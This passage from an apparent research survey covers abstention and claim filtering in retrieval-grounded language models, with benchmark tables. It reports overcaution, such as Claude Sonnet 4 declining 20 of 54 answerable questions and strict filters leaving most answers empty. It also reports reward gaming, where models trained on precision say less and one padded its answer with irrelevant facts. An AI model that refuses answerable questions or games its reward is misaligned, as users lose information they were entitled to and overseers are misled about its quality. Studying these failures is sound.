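| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 85.5% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 79.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 88.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% | 89.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the most right answers, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right more often when it answered. The penalty for a wrong answer determines which of them ranks higher. Gemini has 14.0 more right answers per 100 questions and 3.8 more wrong ones. With penalty λ, Sonnet scores higher only if

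69.8 − 8.0λ > 83.8 − 11.8λ

which gives λ > 14.0/3.8, or about 3.7. Sonnet therefore ranks higher only if a wrong answer costs more than about 3.7 right ones. By the threshold rule for single claims, a penalty of 3.7 means answering only when at least 79% sure. Sonnet passes GPT-5 at a much lower penalty, about 1.5.

The table gives one operating point for each model, so it does not show which has the better risk-coverage curve. Gemini could match Sonnet's answer rate by declining another 17.8% of the questions. To match Sonnet's 8.0% wrong answers as well, Gemini would need to have got 21% of those additional questions wrong, compared with 12% of all the questions it answered. A moderately informative score might select questions that well.

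### Unnecessary withholding

Declining to answer is a mistake if the passages contain the answer. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, measured this with 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, so that models could not answer from memory. Each question came with some passages that contained the answer and others that did not. The researchers created 60 unanswerable questions, mostly by removing the useful passages and in a few cases by making them contradictory or incomplete. The models answered in Japanese and in English.

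| Model | Unanswerable, handled correctly: Japanese | English | Answerable, declined: Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| o3 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% | 86.7% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 22.2% |

Of the 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at recognising unanswerable questions, but on average it also declined answerable ones most often. In English it declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions. GPT-5 recognised unanswerable questions nearly as well and declined only five answerable ones. Llama-3.1-8B often declined answerable questions and was also poor at recognising unanswerable ones, so frequent declining does not always mean that a model can tell which questions are unanswerable. With 54 questions, a difference of two or three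 between models could easily be chance, but the gap between 20 and five is too large for that.

Evaluators need to score answerable and unanswerable questions separately because a combined score depends on the mix. If each of the 114 questions counted equally, a system that declined everything would score 53%. In do Rosario and colleagues' test, where 18 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the same system would score 1.8%, and a system that answered all 18 would lose at most 1.8 points. On four types of answerable question in English, GPT-5 averaged 82.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 65.0%. With the results for unanswerable questions included, Claude's combined score would be higher than GPT-5's only if more than about 84% of users' questions were unanswerable.

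An overall answer rate hides the difference too. If 20 of 100 questions are unanswerable, an assistant that declines exactly those and one that answers them but declines 20 others both have an answer rate of 80%. Two separate rates distinguish them:

unnecessary withholding = answerable questions declined / all answerable questions

unwarranted answering = unanswerable questions answered / all unanswerable questions

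Both rates depend on whether a question counts as answerable from the retrieved passages or from the whole collection. As with fact coverage, a test of the model should use the retrieved passages, while a test of the whole product should use the whole collection so that failed searches count against the product.

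## Removing doubtful claims after the answer is written

A filter deletes from a finished answer only the claims that seem doubtful, whereas declining to answer discards the supported claims too. The most studied filtering method is conformal factuality. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* for answers written from memory, and other researchers have since applied it to retrieval-grounded answers. It guarantees, with a probability the operator chooses, that no unsupported claim remains. An empty answer also meets this guarantee, and most of the successes reported at strict settings are empty answers.

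### How to set the threshold

The operator first collects calibration answers, which should address the kind of questions users will ask. A program splits each answer into claims and scores them, with higher scores meant to indicate that support is more likely. A judge then labels each claim as supported or not. Let *V*ᵢ be the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim in calibration answer *i*, or −∞ if the answer has none. The filter makes that answer fully supported only if it deletes every claim that scores *V*ᵢ or less.

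With *n* calibration answers and a target probability of 1 − α, the operator sorts the values of *V* from lowest to highest and computes a rank, rounding up:

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The threshold is the *k*-th lowest value. If *k* is larger than *n*, the threshold is infinite and the filter deletes everything. The program splits a new answer into claims and scores them in the same way, then deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. A language model then joins the remaining claims into readable text.

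For 30 calibration answers, the formula gives:

| Target | (*n* + 1)(1 − α) | Rank *k* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31 × 0.90 = 27.9 | 28 | Third-highest *V* |
| 95% | 31 × 0.95 = 29.45 | 30 | Highest *V* |

The rule works because a new answer's *V* is equally likely to fall in any of 31 places among the 30 calibration values. It is no higher than the 28th lowest value in 28 out of 31 cases (90.3%), and no higher than the 30th in 30 out of 31 (96.8%). For any target above 96.8%, 30 calibration answers are too few, so the filter deletes everything.

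At the 95% target, a single calibration answer sets the threshold. If the judge mistakenly labels one high-scoring claim as unsupported, the filter may become stricter for every user.

Suppose the three highest values of *V* among the airline's 30 calibration answers are 0.66, 0.71 and 0.83. The threshold is then 0.66 for the 90% target and 0.83 for the 95% target. Answer B contains seven supported claims and one unsupported claim, about vaccination. Suppose the supported claims score 0.88, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.69, 0.61 and 0.48, and the unsupported claim scores 0.58.

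| Target | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims kept | Claim retention | Fact coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7 | 1 | 8/8 | 7/10 |
| 90% | 5 | 0 | 5/8 | 5/10 |
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/10 |

Both targets remove the unsupported claim, but the stricter one removes four more supported claims and leaves the traveller with only the weight limit.

### What the guarantee covers

Mohri and Hashimoto proved that a filtered answer has no unsupported claims with probability at least 1 − α. If the filter only deletes claims and no two values of *V* are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the probability is then between 95% and 98.2%.

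This guarantee is an average over questions, as is BalanceRAG's guarantee for whole answers. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, which BalanceRAG's is not, so an unlucky set can produce too low a threshold. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers into calibration and test halves, the measured rate of full support had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test half held only 25 answers.

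The proof assumes that the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. The step that joins the remaining claims must also not add or drop any.

The labels must also be correct, and as with BalanceRAG, they determine what is guaranteed. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels, so they labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google. Their guarantee therefore concerns whether claims are true rather than whether the retrieved text supports them.

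In early tests, Mohri and Hashimoto applied the filter to answers that GPT-4 wrote without retrieval. The filter scored each claim by how many of five alternative answers to the same question also contained it. On biographies, it raised the share of answers with no false or unverifiable claim from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. But Mohri and Hashimoto warned that the threshold for keeping a claim could be so high that the remaining answers are uninformative or empty.

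### Why an empty answer counts as a success

An answer with no claims contains no unsupported claim, so it meets the guarantee. The success rate therefore combines two different outcomes:

Pr(success) = 1 − Pr(non-empty) + Pr(non-empty) × Pr(full support given non-empty)

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, report both probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. At the 95% target, 17.23% of answers were non-empty, and 89.14% of those were fully supported. The success rate is then

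1 − 0.1723 + 0.1723 × 0.8914 ≈ 0.98

but only 0.1723 × 0.8914, or about 15%, of questions received a non-empty, fully supported answer. Without the filter, 65% did. (The products are approximate because the published rates are averages over many divisions of the data.)

The same calculation for other targets shows how the cost grows:

| Target | Fully supported, per 100 questions | With an unsupported claim | Empty | Claim retention |
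|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 | 63% |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 | 36% |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 | 11% |

The 80% target halves the number of flawed answers and loses only about three fully supported ones, although the remaining answers are often shorter. Raising the target from 90% to 95% avoids six more flawed answers but loses another 28 fully supported ones. This is worthwhile only if a flawed answer does more than four times as much harm as a fully supported one does good.

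An empty answer is the right result when the documents don't contain the information. That is unlikely to explain most of the empty answers here, since Rehman and Yeh chose only questions whose answers they could trace to Wikipedia.

### Results with several rounds of search

Rehman and Yeh ran two studies of conformal factuality in systems that search more than once. The earlier one, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), tested a system that searches up to three times and rewrites its query after each search. In the agentic study, which includes the GPT-6 Luna results above, the model decides whether to search again or stop.

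Each study used two models and 60 questions from each of three sets. For each combination of model and question set, the researchers split the 60 answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The table gives average results at the 95% target.

| Search and model | HotpotQA: non-empty | Claims retained | Natural Questions: non-empty | Claims retained | TriviaQA: non-empty | Claims retained |
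|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 8.4% | 31.9% | 14.9% | 51.4% | 28.2% |
| Multi-hop, GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 48.4% | 31.1% |
| Agentic, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 27.1% | 21.0% | 11.8% | 60.2% | 39.1% |
| Agentic, GPT-6 Luna | 36.5% | 23.6% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 51.2% | 43.2% |

Every combination kept less than half of its claims. At the 90% target, the multi-hop systems kept 20–60% of their claims and gave non-empty answers to 32–78% of questions. The two studies do not show which way of searching is better, because Rehman and Yeh did not design them as a matched comparison.

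The success rate can be misleading, as GPT-4o-mini's results on Natural Questions show. At the 95% target, 96.43% of its filtered answers met the guarantee, but only 9.70% were non-empty, and 71.72% of those were fully supported. That is no better than some of the unfiltered results from the six multi-hop combinations, where 55.60–76.03% of answers were fully supported. The 71.72% is a rough estimate, because each test set of 30 had only about three non-empty answers.

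The scoring rule may be part of the problem. Both studies used one from Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*. It compares vectors that stand for the meaning of the question *x*, each retrieved passage *d* and the claim *c*:

score(*c*) = max(0, max over *d* of sim(*x*, *d*) · sim(*c*, *d*))

A claim scores highly if it resembles a passage that resembles the question. The agentic study replaces the question with the query that found the passage. The score measures whether a claim is on topic, not whether the passage supports it. For example, "The fee is €50" resembles a passage that gives the fee as €60 about as closely as "The fee is €60" does.

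The rule can also delete accurate claims. One of Feng and colleagues' test questions is how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The claim that no exact waiting time is specified was accurate but scored 0.231, so the filter removed it even at a 75% target, where the threshold was 0.257. Feng and colleagues consider the removal an advantage because they judge the claim irrelevant, but someone deciding when to take the drug might want to know it.

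GPT-6 Luna's results on Natural Questions are consistent with a score that only weakly separates supported claims from unsupported ones. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of claims kept from 63% to 11%, but the share of kept claims that were supported rose only from 86.8% to 90.2%.

The labels are another weakness of both studies. Each model split its own answers into claims and judged whether they were supported, so a model that misread a passage while writing could repeat the mistake when judging. The judge also labelled some claims "irrelevant", and these counted as unsupported. The 100 repetitions reuse the same 60 answers, so they do not make up for the small number of questions.

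### Whether the remaining text answers the question

A non-empty answer may still have lost the claim the user needed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, therefore proposed four measures to report with the success rate:

- the non-empty rate, which is the share of answers with at least one claim left
- full support among non-empty answers
- sufficient correctness, which is the share of answers with enough correct information to recover the answer to the question
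- conditional sufficient correctness, which is the same share among answers that were sufficient before filtering

Conditional sufficient correctness is the share of initially sufficient answers that remain sufficient after filtering. It isolates the filter's effect by excluding answers the model had already left insufficient. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are sufficient before filtering and 40 are afterwards. Sufficient correctness is 40%, but conditional sufficient correctness is 50% (40 of 80).

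Chen and colleagues tested filters on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions. They gave the models reference texts chosen to contain the necessary information, so failed searches did not affect the results. On the biographies, the filters still kept few of the correct claims at high targets, whichever type of score they used.

They also tested the filter on answers unlike those used for calibration. They set its thresholds with 50 GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applied those thresholds to answers from smaller open models. The success rate often fell below the target, especially on mathematics. With some scores, the filter met the target for one model but not for another, and it did so by discarding most correct claims.

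In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test answers with false ones that a model judged to be errors it could plausibly make. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. At 25%, adding the same share of false claims to the calibration answers brought the success rate back to the target but left many more answers empty. When only 10% were added, the success rate stayed well below the target. The test is harsh because the researchers selected false claims that a model found convincing, but it shows that recalibration cannot make up for a score that doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

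GPT-5 nano produced the labels in this study. On 200 claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73.0%). But when people disagree this often about individual claims, a 95% guarantee holds only by one judge's standard, and another judge could find many more flawed answers.

### Better scores

A score that ranked every supported claim above every unsupported one would let the filter remove all the errors and nothing else. Chen and colleagues found that larger scoring models did not reliably rank claims better. Llama models improved with size, but the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one. Asking the scorer for a number instead of a yes or no improved the ranking, as did averaging several responses and showing the scorer the reference text.

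On biographies, small entailment models were a good alternative to asking language models for confidence scores. One with 184 million weights, which compared each claim with the whole reference text, matched or beat the language models that Chen and colleagues tested. They say it needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, but their own estimates imply about 29 times less. On mathematics, filtering by the language models' scores kept more correct claims.

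Feng and colleagues report a much larger gain with Conformal-RAG, which combines retrieval with the similarity score described above. On biographies at an 85% target, it removed 8.9% of claims, while a filter that relied on the model's confidence removed 86.8%. However, the model in the comparison answered without retrieval, so the difference comes partly from better answers and partly from the better score. They note that the model with retrieval made fewer false claims, and in many cases the filter had almost nothing to remove.

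The same effect appears in Rehman and Yeh's agentic study. On TriviaQA, 85% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before filtering, and the filter kept 98% of claims at the 80% target. At an 85% target, which Feng and colleagues used, the share of claims removed in Rehman and Yeh's two studies ranged from 17% (GPT-6 Luna on TriviaQA) to 70% (GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions), although both studies used essentially the same score. Conformal filtering therefore removes the fewest claims when the answers already nearly meet the target.

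### Separate thresholds and changing questions

A single threshold can satisfy the guarantee on average and still fail one group of users. Ye, Pan and Li point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold can be too lenient for hard questions and too strict for easy ones. If 80% of an airline's questions are about baggage and 20% are about pets, success rates of 95% on baggage and 70% on pets still average 90%.

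Cherian and colleagues proposed adjusting the threshold for each new question so that the guarantee holds within every group, and lowering the target where a strict one would delete too much. According to Feng and colleagues, this keeps more claims but lowers the overall success rate, and fitting a threshold for each question is barely practical.

Conformal-RAG uses a simpler method, dividing the calibration answers into groups and setting a separate threshold for each. On five sets of medical questions, the success rate was close to the target in every group. This method requires more labelling because each group needs enough calibration answers. A group needs at least nine answers for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target under the rank formula. With fewer, the filter deletes everything in that group.

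Fixed groups do not help when the mix of questions changes over time. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the threshold as the mix changes, giving more weight to calibration answers to questions like the current ones. This requires no new labels. In tests that included prompts from real users, the method kept to its target error rate better than earlier methods. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because the average error rate approaches the target only as the numbers of questions and calibration answers grow. The method also assumes that the calibration data contain some examples of every kind of question, so it could not adapt to an entirely new topic.

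### Allowing a limited share of unsupported claims

Much of the deletion happens because the filter must remove every unsupported claim. *CiteGuard* (2026) aims only to limit the share of unsupported claims among those the filter keeps. It converts each claim's score into a p-value, which measures how unusual such a high score would be for an unsupported claim. It then chooses which claims to keep using a procedure for limiting false discoveries when testing many hypotheses at once.

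With the limit on the share of unsupported claims set at 10%, *CiteGuard*'s filter reduced that share from 28–31% to below 10% and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. Rehman and Yeh's filters kept far fewer supported claims at strict targets. However, an answer with several claims can easily still contain an unsupported one after *CiteGuard*'s filtering. Its goal therefore suits readers who will check the important claims, but those who rely on the whole answer need the stricter goal.

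### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Deleting a doubtful claim also discards the part of it that is probably right. A model may be unsure that someone was born in London but confident that the person was born in England. Replacing "London" with "England" would keep that part. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof covers such replacements, because it applies to any method that makes an answer progressively less specific and can end by stating nothing.

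Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, developed a method that replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones. The model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each. If a claim falls below the chosen confidence threshold, the model writes increasingly vague versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold and deletes the claim only if none does. The model then rewrites the answer from the selected claims.

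To measure how much information a replacement keeps, Goren and colleagues count how many people or things fit the description:

information = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(number of that type)

The database Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information that deleting it would lose.

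Goren and colleagues compared replacement with deletion for five models, using 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information retained and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Replacement reduced the area by an average of 20.68% on the biographies and 13.24% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Asking a model to revise its answer by removing or softening doubtful claims worked less well. With the same amount of information retained, the share of unsupported claims was about 11 percentage points higher on biographies and 4 points higher on the other questions.

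These gains may not carry over to retrieval-grounded answers, because the models answered without retrieved documents and the judge checked their claims against Wikipedia. The method also depends on the model's confidence, so it leaves high-confidence errors in the answer.

The information measure does not reflect what a particular reader needs. People and language models that compared the original and revised answers generally preferred the revised ones, though how strongly depended on the model that wrote the answers. But if the airline's assistant is unsure of the fee and replaces "€60 each way" with "there is a fee", the claim is safer but the traveller still doesn't know what the trip will cost.

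## Changing how the model answers: instructions, training and retrieval

An operator can change how the model writes an answer, instead of filtering the finished one, through instructions, further training or better passages. Any of these can reduce unsupported claims just by making the model say less, which trades away coverage. A change avoids this trade-off if the system makes fewer unsupported claims and still states at least as many supported ones. When two systems answer different shares of the questions, the fair comparison is at the same answer rate. Many of the studies below count wrong answers instead of unsupported claims.

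### A short instruction

The easiest change is to the prompt. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests the effect of a short instruction when the passages cover only some parts of a question. The November 2026 pilot has five scenarios about UK immigration, study abroad and software. In each, a user asks three things at once, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough.

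Mohammadi wrote the passages by hand, so the test involves no search. Each scenario has six versions: three cover one part each, two cover two parts, and one covers all three. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. The partial versions are also meant to include passages that could lead a model to an unsupported conclusion. In one, the passages establish that a visa applicant pays the health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but not what the payment buys. A model may conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

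In Mohammadi's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times with each of two prompts. The default prompt introduced the passages as reference material and gave no rule for using them. The other prompt added "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to point out any part of the question the material did not cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers. It counted an answer that said nothing about an uncovered part as correctly withholding, and it counted any claim that went beyond the passages as unsupported, even if the claim was true or hedged.

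| Result | Claude, default | Claude, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts answered, with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts refused on safety or policy grounds | 1% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

The first three rows exclude refused parts. With the instruction, Claude made fewer unsupported claims and still answered every covered part. Llama withheld about 17 of the 250 covered parts in its answers, but it also refused less often. The published rates imply that it had refused about 32 covered parts under the default prompt, so the instruction did not reduce the number it answered. Users lose any true information the models had been adding from memory, but Mohammadi did not measure how much of what they added was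 true.

Most of the remaining errors were dropped qualifiers, one of the disputed cases described earlier. According to the passages, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered "No". In another case, most programmes require a score of 6.5, but a model wrote that the score needed is 6.5. The judge often missed such changes. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found added claims in 17% of the covered parts for the instructed Claude and 19% for the instructed Llama, compared with the first judge's 2% and 8%.

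Under the default prompt, the second judge also scored the two models about the same. It found that Claude handled 30% of all parts correctly and Llama 32%, compared with 54% and 44% according to the first judge. With the instruction, Claude stayed ahead under both judges. The main result also held, because with the instruction the second judge found unsupported claims in only 2% of Claude's uncovered parts and 9% of Llama's.

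RAGAS, the toolkit that measures support precision, did not work for this task. Mohammadi ran it on 20 hand-labelled responses from an earlier round, and all 20 scored below 1, including the five with no unsupported claims. RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, so the model loses points for doing what the instruction asked.

The pilot is small, and one person wrote the cases, the marking rules and the hand labels. On 30 parts from the instructed runs, the first judge agreed with the hand labels 20 times and the second 22 times. Because Claude's result was nearly perfect, these cases cannot distinguish between strong models. Instructions also do not always work this well. In do Rosario and colleagues' test, Google's product largely failed to follow one.

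### Misleading passages

An instruction to stay within the passages offers no protection when the passages are wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) compared missing and misleading evidence on the same questions. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with five passages for each question. In the "missing" condition, all five passages ranked highly in the search but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a false one. For example, he changed the name in a passage about the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest of the text the same.

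The table shows how often the models answered. Even the basic prompt told them to use only the passages.

| Method | Answer missing | Answer false | Answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to withhold if the passages are insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Withhold if the model's memory gives a different answer | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
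| Withhold if an entailment model finds that a passage contradicts the model's memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With the instruction, the models almost never answered when the information was missing, but they still answered 41.6% of the misleading questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. A checker who compared such an answer with the passages would call it supported. The instruction concerns whether the passages contain an answer, and in the misleading condition they do contain one.

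The instruction also led the models to withhold right answers when the passages were good. They withheld 378 answers that they had given under the basic prompt, of which about 205 were wrong and 173 right. This was only slightly better than withholding the same number at random, which would have removed about 215 right answers, since about 57% of their answers had been right.

Comparing the passages with the model's memory caught more of the planted answers but also withheld many more correct ones. The simple comparison withheld answers to half of the questions that the models had answered correctly from good passages, and the entailment check withheld answers to 31% of them. The entailment check also failed when the model's memory and the altered passage agreed on the same wrong answer. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not remedies.

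### Rewards for support and detail

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. As explained earlier, rewarding support precision alone teaches the model to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried such a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and their model's answers became much shorter and less detailed.

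A reward for detail creates a different shortcut. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward with three terms:

reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + *a* · log(1 + *S*) + *b* · *r*

Here *S* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *r* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights *a* and *b* set how much detail and relevance count. The logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before.

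For the airline answers, the first two terms give 0.67 + 1.10*a* for A, 0.78 + 2.08*a* for B and 0.62 + 2.20*a* for C. B scores highest if *a* is below about 1.4 and C scores highest above that, so a trainer who values detail too highly would teach the model to write answers like C.

Across six sets of questions that call for long answers, the trained model's rate of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts. A judge also preferred its answers more than half the time. However, the answers were written from memory and checked against web searches. Two versions of VeriScore, the claim-checking method described earlier, supplied the training reward and the test. The answers may also still contain irrelevant detail, a problem Amatya and colleagues found with a method whose reward includes the same first term.

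In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains from this kind of reward. They compared several training methods on five sets of questions that Chen and colleagues had also used. They scored the answers with F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Reliability labels | Trained to withhold |
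|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 63.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 24.2 |

The VeriScore reward clearly helped Llama and slightly helped the largest Qwen model, but it did not help the two smaller Qwen models. Training models to withhold whole answers worked badly for all of them, because a model that declines to give a long answer also leaves out every claim it could have supported.

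Luo and colleagues' own method, "reliability labels", teaches the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable ones. To create the training examples, they checked each step with VeriScore and had GPT-5 remove or soften anything in the answer that rested on an unreliable step. This editing raised the average share of supported claims in a sample of 1,000 answers from 67.8% to 79.8%. The trained models had higher F1@K, which combines precision and detail, so any loss of detail was smaller than the gain in precision. The combined score does not show whether detail was lost.

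Other rewards discourage padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared before training and penalises excessive length. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each long answer a yes-or-no score for factual correctness and subtracts penalties for formatting errors and poor information density. Like full support, a yes-or-no score strongly favours answers that omit doubtful claims.

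### Rewards for withholding

For short answers, the reward can give separate values to right, withheld and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses +1, 0 and −1 respectively. Its training method compares each attempt with the average reward for all attempts at the same question. If wrong and withheld answers both score −1, training does not favour withholding over answering wrongly. With the three-valued reward, a withheld answer scores above the average whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones. The model therefore learns to answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, which is the threshold rule for λ = 1.

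The table gives averages over four question sets for answers produced with retrieved passages. The judge compared these answers with reference answers, so the results measure correctness. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model and training | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Withheld | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
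| Llama-3.1-8B, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-valued reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 72% |

Llama trained with the three-valued reward gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained model, while Qwen gives one fewer right answer and 32 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Compared with training on the two-valued reward, Llama gives 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, and Qwen gives 10.3 fewer right answers and 35.5 fewer wrong ones. Both trade-offs are worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

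Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for withholding, using Llama and the question set on which they had trained it.

| Reward for withholding | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of zero is best, but they scored the models with λ = 1, the penalty that this reward implies. Raising the reward to +0.5 loses 6.1 right answers and avoids 3.6 wrong ones, so +0.5 is the better choice for an operator who considers a wrong answer more than about 1.7 times as bad as a right one is good.

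Much of the benefit may come from better answers rather than better decisions about when to withhold them. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with the TruthRL reward and compared them with the untrained models. They withheld the untrained models' least confident answers until the answer rates matched. None of the models had retrieved passages. On average, 26.9% of the TruthRL models' answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% of the untrained models' answers. But the two methods were equally good at choosing what to withhold. With each method, the untrained model had got about 84% of the withheld questions wrong.

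Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and withheld the least confident answers afterwards. A small predictor scored confidence from the model's internal activations. At the same answer rate, 26.0% of answers were wrong, slightly fewer than with TruthRL. This approach also lets the operator adjust the confidence threshold, whereas a model that has learned when to withhold has a single balance between answering and withholding. Retraining with a different reward for withholding did not reliably change that balance. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points, a much smaller effect than Wei and colleagues found with retrieval.

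### Asking for a level of accuracy

A model could also learn to follow a target for the share of correct claims, set in the prompt, so that users can choose between caution and detail. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B to do this for biographies written without retrieved documents. They had the model write biographies, used GPT-4 to split each one into claims, and had the model rate its confidence in each claim. They then deleted the claims with the lowest ratings until the share of correct ones reached the target. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples.

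The test covered 183 other people. The table shows the share of biographies that met each target.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training made fully correct biographies possible, but setting an accuracy target controls the output poorly. A biography with no errors also meets the 80% target, so a user who wants 80% would do better to ask for 100%. Stating a target without training did not help. That instruction asked the model to judge its own knowledge, which is harder than checking whether a passage covers the question, as Mohammadi's test required.

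Gong and colleagues report that the trained model gives slightly more information at the same level of accuracy. They define information in two ways, as correct claims relative to length and as all claims, right or wrong. Under the second definition, an extra false claim makes a biography more informative, so their results are weak evidence that training improves both accuracy and informativeness.

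### Showing the model more of each source

Better passages can raise support without making the model more cautious. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop. The system received the title and abstract of a research paper as its question, searched 1,062 documents and wrote a report with citations. Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model saw. In half of the runs, the search results were replaced with the papers cited in the original paper.

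An entailment model judged whether each cited source supported the claim it was cited for. Citation recall is the share of the original paper's references that the report cites. It only approximates fact coverage, since a report can cite the right paper and still omit the relevant fact.

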